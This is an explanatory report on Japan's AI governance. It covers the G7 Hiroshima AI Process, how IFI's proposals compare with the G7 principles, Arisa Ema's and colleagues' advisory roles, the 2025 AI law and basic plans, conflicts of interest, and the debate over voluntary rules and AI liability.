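The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process after its May 2023 summit in Hiroshima, to agree on how to handle advanced AI, especially generative AI. On 30 October it published 11 principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop such systems. The G7's digital ministers endorsed a wider policy framework on 1 December, according to CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*.

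As part of that framework, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* extended the 11 principles, where relevant, to everyone who develops, provides or uses advanced AI, and added a twelfth.

| IFI's proposal in 2023 | The G7's principles | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt international standards | Principle 10 promotes international technical standards | Close |
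| Teach people to use AI responsibly | Principle 12 asks everyone involved to improve digital literacy | Close |
| Share reports of accidents | Principle 4 covers sharing information about incidents | Close |
| Set out each participant's responsibilities | The introduction recognises that responsibilities differ but doesn't assign them | Partial |
| Make national systems of rules compatible | No separate principle | Weak |
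| Compensate victims and monitor contracts | Nothing comparable | None |

The G7 also called for watermarks or similar ways to identify AI-generated content, which IFI had not proposed.

The twelfth principle and the extension to users are the most interesting matches. IFI had argued in September that the debate focused too much on developers and providers, and the G7 widened its principles less than three months later. The September draft went to experts in government, so officials may well have read it.

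That still isn't evidence that IFI caused the change. Japan's communications ministry had published guidelines covering AI users in 2019, and IFI drew on them for its diagram of responsibilities. The G7 could have used the same source. Support for standards and literacy was also widespread by then. On compatible rules, IFI clearly borrowed from the G7, taking the phrase "interoperability between AI governance frameworks" from a ministers' text of April 2023. The G7's principles don't cite IFI. Drafting records or negotiators' accounts could show whether IFI's proposals made a difference.

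People connected with the recommendations have since focused on putting the G7's results into practice, for example in the 2025 *HAIP Handbook* by Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi. Hiroki Habuka of Kyoto University, who commented on both sets of recommendations, examined the code of conduct as a basis for a common international framework in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025). The Process now has a Friends Group of supporting countries, which adopted its action plan for the year in Tokyo in March 2026, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's page *Hiroshima AI Process*.

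## Advisory roles in Japanese and international AI policy

Arisa Ema has sat on many of the Japanese government's expert panels on AI since 2016, as well as several international ones. Hideaki Shiroyama has mostly advised on other technologies. The law professor Jyouji Shishido, an affiliated member of IFI, has the newest role, chairing a panel that began work on AI liability in November 2026. None of these positions carries the power to decide policy.

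### How an advisory council works

A ministry or the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across the government, sets up an advisory council and chooses its members. Officials usually write the text, and the members comment on it.

The main task of the expert panel that now advises on AI strategy is to comment on the AI basic plan, the national strategy required by the AI law of 2025. On 12 September 2025, the minister for AI strategy presented officials' outline of the first plan to the AI Strategy Headquarters, which consists of the prime minister and the whole cabinet. The panel first met a week later. According to the minutes, its members elected the engineering professor Yutaka Matsuo as chair and then gave their views on the outline in turn.

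The plan's first revision also began at the top of government, when the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the minister in December 2025 to add investment targets, regulatory reform, training and a data strategy. Working groups under the panel met in February and March, and the Cabinet Office's AI policy office then wrote a discussion draft on those themes for the experts to consider in April.

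Officials also drafted the AI law. In a January 2025 Cabinet Office paper, they revised the bill's wording after an earlier review, even distinguishing measures "for" promoting AI from measures "concerning" its promotion.

Panel members can get a passage changed if officials agree. At the second meeting, in November 2025, a senior Cabinet Office official told them that the outline was open to revision. But ministers make the final decision. At a ten-minute meeting on 19 December, the Headquarters adopted the first plan, along with guidelines on the proper use of AI, exactly as proposed.

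The public could comment on the second plan only from 19 to 23 June 2026. The consultation drew about 9,000 comments, and the panel discussed a revised text three days after it closed. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, complained that less than a week was too short and asked for about a month. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer on the panel, suspected that bots had sent many of the comments. The members then left the final wording to Matsuo, according to the minutes of 26 June.

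### Who has sat where

The dates for Ema in this table come mainly from her CV. The government's lists and minutes confirm her seats on the two strategy bodies.

| Japanese government body | Members | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory Board on AI and Human Society, Cabinet Office | Ema, 2016–2017 | A report on AI and society, March 2017 |
| Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI, Cabinet Office | Ema, 2018–2019 and again from 2020 | The Social Principles, March 2019 |
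| AI Network Society conference, communications ministry | Shiroyama and Shishido; Ema in 2016, and in its AI governance study group from 2018 | Guidelines for developers (2017) and users (2019) |
| Study group on guidelines for AI businesses, industry ministry | Ema, from 2023 | AI Guidelines for Business, 2024, revised 2025 |
| AI Strategy Council, Cabinet Office | Ema, from May 2023 | Advice on generative AI and on the AI law |
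| Expert panel on AI strategy, under the AI Strategy Headquarters | Ema, from September 2025 | Comments on the two basic plans |
| Liability panel, meeting at the Digital Agency | Shishido, chair, from November 2026 | Report due as early as June 2027 |

Ema has also joined government groups on intellectual property, the metaverse, online information and the justice ministry's use of AI.

The AI Network Society conference is the only body on which all three have documented roles. Shiroyama is one of its organising members (*kanji*), and Shishido is an ordinary member. Both appear on an earlier member list and a later one. The later list uses a company name that NTT Data adopted in 2023, but neither list is dated, so it is unclear which of the conference's guidelines they worked on.

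This is Shiroyama's only well-documented AI advisory position. The Tokyo Foundation also lists his roles on government councils for higher education, nuclear safety, consumer safety and space policy, and mentions "AI/IT" last. Neither Shiroyama nor Shishido appears on the AI Strategy Council's first member list or the expert panel's list of 16 members.

Outside Japan, Ema has been in the Global Partnership on AI's working group on the future of work since 2020. Her OECD profile lists her as a member of the OECD's expert group on AI risk and accountability. In 2023 she joined the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. Its task was to propose how countries could govern AI together, and its final report in September 2024 recommended an international scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments. She has been on a global commission on military AI since 2024. Earlier, she advised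 the World Health Organization on AI in health (2019–2021) and served on a World Economic Forum council (2020–2021). WHO's *Professor Arisa Ema* confirms the UN and Global Partnership roles.

Kit Kitamura, a visiting researcher at IFI, supervises technical work as a principal expert at Japan's AI Safety Institute, according to the AI Standards Hub. The safety institute opened in February 2024 and evaluates AI models. Its head, Akiko Murakami, sits on the expert panel with Ema.

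### From principles to an AI law

The Social Principles of 2019 are the most durable text Ema helped produce. They rest on three values: human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. Both basic plans name them as the ideal that policy should realise, although the second also directs the government to reconsider them for a society rebuilt around AI.

They had little effect on the strategies that followed. In *Norms in New Technological Domains*, Ichikawa (2025) found that 2.5% of the sentences in Japan's 2022 AI strategy were about governance, compared with 24% in Britain's strategy and 65% in an EU white paper. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the EU paper was partly a proposal for regulation.

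ChatGPT changed the government's priorities. The AI Strategy Council, which had eight members, first met in May 2023 and that month published a summary of the issues, mostly about the risks of generative AI. In June it asked the communications and industry ministries to merge their separate guidelines. The result was the AI Guidelines for Business of April 2024, which have no legal force and which the ministries revised in March 2025. The minutes of the council's sixth meeting, *第6回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), show that Ema kept her seat when she moved to Tokyo College.

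In February 2024 a project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed a stricter approach that would require developers of the most advanced systems to notify the government and report to it. Ema attended the council's meeting that May, which discussed what AI legislation should look like (*第9回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨*, 2024). An interim report followed in February 2025, and parliament passed the law on 28 May.

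The law contains neither new penalties nor the reporting duty. It created the Headquarters, required a basic plan and required businesses to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate cases where AI has violated people's rights and give companies guidance and advice. The law has been fully in force since 1 September 2025.

The best official evidence that experts shaped the law is in the summary of the council's meeting of 2 June 2025, *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨*, where the minister, Minoru Kiuchi, said that the bill had built on the interim report. His remark is evidence that the experts had influence as a group, but it doesn't show what Ema contributed. She was not among the five members present that day.

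### What Ema asked for, and what she got

The expert panel's minutes summarise each member's remarks, so it is possible to compare Ema's requests with the finished plans.

In September 2025 she asked for the first plan to include the dignity of each individual. She also wanted the word "trustworthy" in the government's slogan, "the most AI-friendly country in the world". She argued that Japan had earned trust abroad by mediating between American support for innovation and European support for regulation.

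Both ideas are in the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), which describes a society "where individual dignity is respected" and has "Trustworthy AI" in its subtitle. The subtitle was not in an earlier draft but was in the version that went to ministers on 19 December. The timing fits, but this is weak evidence of influence. The slogan didn't change. "Trustworthy AI" was already a stock phrase in Japanese policy, and dignity had been in the Social Principles since 2019. Ema may have been reminding officials of commitments they already accepted.

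Her objections are a better test, because they show what happened when she and the government disagreed. At a meeting in November 2025, she warned that foreign readers could misunderstand the word "counteroffensive" (*hanten kōsei*), which officials used for Japan's attempt to catch up in AI. Yuko Harayama, head of the Global Partnership's Tokyo centre, also disliked the word because it implied that Japan was behind. The minister, Kimi Onoda, had used it when opening the meeting. The government kept the word, translating it as "strategic offensive" in the official English version of the first plan and repeating the original Japanese in the second.

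At the same meeting Ema proposed rewarding companies that govern their AI well, modelled on ESG investing, in which investors favour companies with good environmental, social and governance records. If responsible companies found it easier to raise money, voluntary rules would have some force. She also opposed simple targets for how many people use AI, since organisations might adopt it only to meet the target, and suggested counting shared examples of useful applications instead. She was absent from the panel's meeting of 5 December, the last before ministers adopted the plan.

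In April 2026, Ema again argued for investment rewards and called for philosophers, anthropologists and other humanities scholars to join the discussion. The second plan includes tax measures and support for small companies, among other measures to attract investment, but no reward for good governance.

In June 2026 Ema told the panel that the second plan had too little about accountability, and that human rights, democracy and power deserved attention alongside security. She also said that a companion strategy for AI in particular sectors focused too much on the economy, especially in public services and care. The word "accountability" appeared only in a footnote, both in the draft then before the panel and in the text that went to ministers in July. Officials made other changes between the two versions, including new measures against the unauthorised use of people's voices, so the draft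 was still open to revision. In both versions, officials also promised further work on who should be liable for harm, which covers part of Ema's concern in different words.

Politicians seem to have had more success. In April 2026 the Liberal Democratic Party's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) called for "AI transformation", meaning a redesign of institutions on the assumption that AI exists. MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026) reports that the same term became the central theme of the second plan, which the cabinet approved on 14 July. The party and officials may have developed the idea together, so the shared term doesn't prove who influenced whom.

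Ema has had regular access to ministers, but the minutes and drafts show no case in which she clearly changed a decision. They would not record private conversations with officials, where a respected adviser might have more influence.

### Independence and ties to industry

A researcher who advises the government on AI policy may later have to judge policies she helped to shape. She may also soften her criticism to keep her seat, since the government chooses its advisers. Shiroyama is in a similar position, because he has written about the strengths and weaknesses of non-binding guidelines while belonging to a conference that produces them. Government grants have also paid for some of the group's research.

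One argument for academics advising the government is that it needs their help. Japanese civil servants normally spend their whole careers in government, and Ichikawa notes that only the communications and industry ministries have much AI expertise. The Cabinet Office, which has to coordinate the rest of government, relies on staff lent to it for short periods. If academics refused to advise, companies would probably fill more of the gap. Seven of the panel's 16 members already come from companies, including Sony, NEC and the AI developer Sakana AI.

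Ema's record also suggests that advisers can disagree with the government openly. She criticised its language and priorities in front of ministers, and was still on the panel in June 2026. But her proposals would mostly make voluntary rules work better, and she hasn't used the panel to demand binding ones. Her case therefore shows little about how the government would treat an adviser who rejected its whole approach.

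Since 2018, Ema has also been on the board of the Japan Deep Learning Association, which promotes the use of deep learning in industry. She chaired the association's public affairs committee, according to an older World Economic Forum biography. Since 2019 she has also sat on the ethics committee of ABEJA, an AI company. She and ABEJA's chief executive, Yosuke Okada, are both members of the government panel, where they advise on rules that would affect the company.

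There seems to be no published criticism of these ties, and no public reply from Ema. She discloses both roles on her CV but doesn't say whether they are paid. Her research depends on working with the people who build AI, and an ethics committee with no outsiders would be worse. In her recorded remarks on the panel, she never asks for lighter rules on AI companies. Still, the panel's published member list gives only each person's main job, so a reader of the minutes would not learn about either tie. The panel could easily improve the list by including members' other interests.

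### The argument over voluntary rules

Supporters of Japan's approach argue that voluntary rules have more force there than they would elsewhere. *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it*, published by KeAi in October 2026, summarises a review by Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo. Japanese ministries have long steered companies through recommendations, and companies care about compliance and their reputation, so guidelines can constrain them. Japan is also short of workers, and Wang and Yokoyama think its most urgent problem is that people use AI too little, which strict rules would not fix.

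Ichikawa agrees with Shiroyama about the flexibility of guidelines, and adds that Japan does change binding law where AI can injure people, as it did for driverless vehicles. The Japanese government partly funded Ichikawa's paper. Miho Naganuma of NEC told the panel that obligations unique to Japan would be expensive for companies that operate internationally.

The approach has had some success. Personal use of generative AI has risen sharply since the law passed, and the share of companies trying it is close to international levels. But there is no evidence that the law caused this, and the increase doesn't show that people are using AI more safely. The gap between large and small companies in putting AI to real use also hasn't narrowed.

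The case against relying on voluntary compliance is strongest where goodwill is missing. Ichikawa accepts that guidelines often fail to reach small companies and that malicious users will ignore them. Wang and Yokoyama warn that voluntary compliance gives weak protection against rare disasters, and that a law designed to promote AI could make later regulation harder. Naoto Ikegai, a law professor on the expert panel, has asked the government to monitor whether companies follow its guidelines and to write a specific code of conduct for developers of large general-purpose models. He also pointed out that the law relies on companies to volunteer information.

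Voluntary rules are a poor defence against fraud, cyberattacks or a serious accident with an advanced model, though they look reasonable for a large company with a reputation to protect. The government has begun to accept these limits. Under the second basic plan, it will keep the AI law under constant review, partly because AI agents can now find and exploit unknown flaws in software. In June 2026 Matsuo announced a new working group on AI rules.

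Liability is the most concrete part of this shift. If an AI agent makes a purchase its user didn't want, current law doesn't make clear whether the user, the service provider or the developer is responsible. On 24 November 2026, Shishido's panel of 12 experts first met to discuss this and related questions, Jiji Press reported in *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026). Jiji named only the chair, so Ema or Shiroyama could be among the other 11. Akihisa Shiozaki, the state minister for digital transformation, told the panel he wanted to avoid a "vacuum of responsibility". Ema had given the government almost the same warning in June, but so had Naganuma and Fukuoka, and the draft they were discussing already covered the subject.
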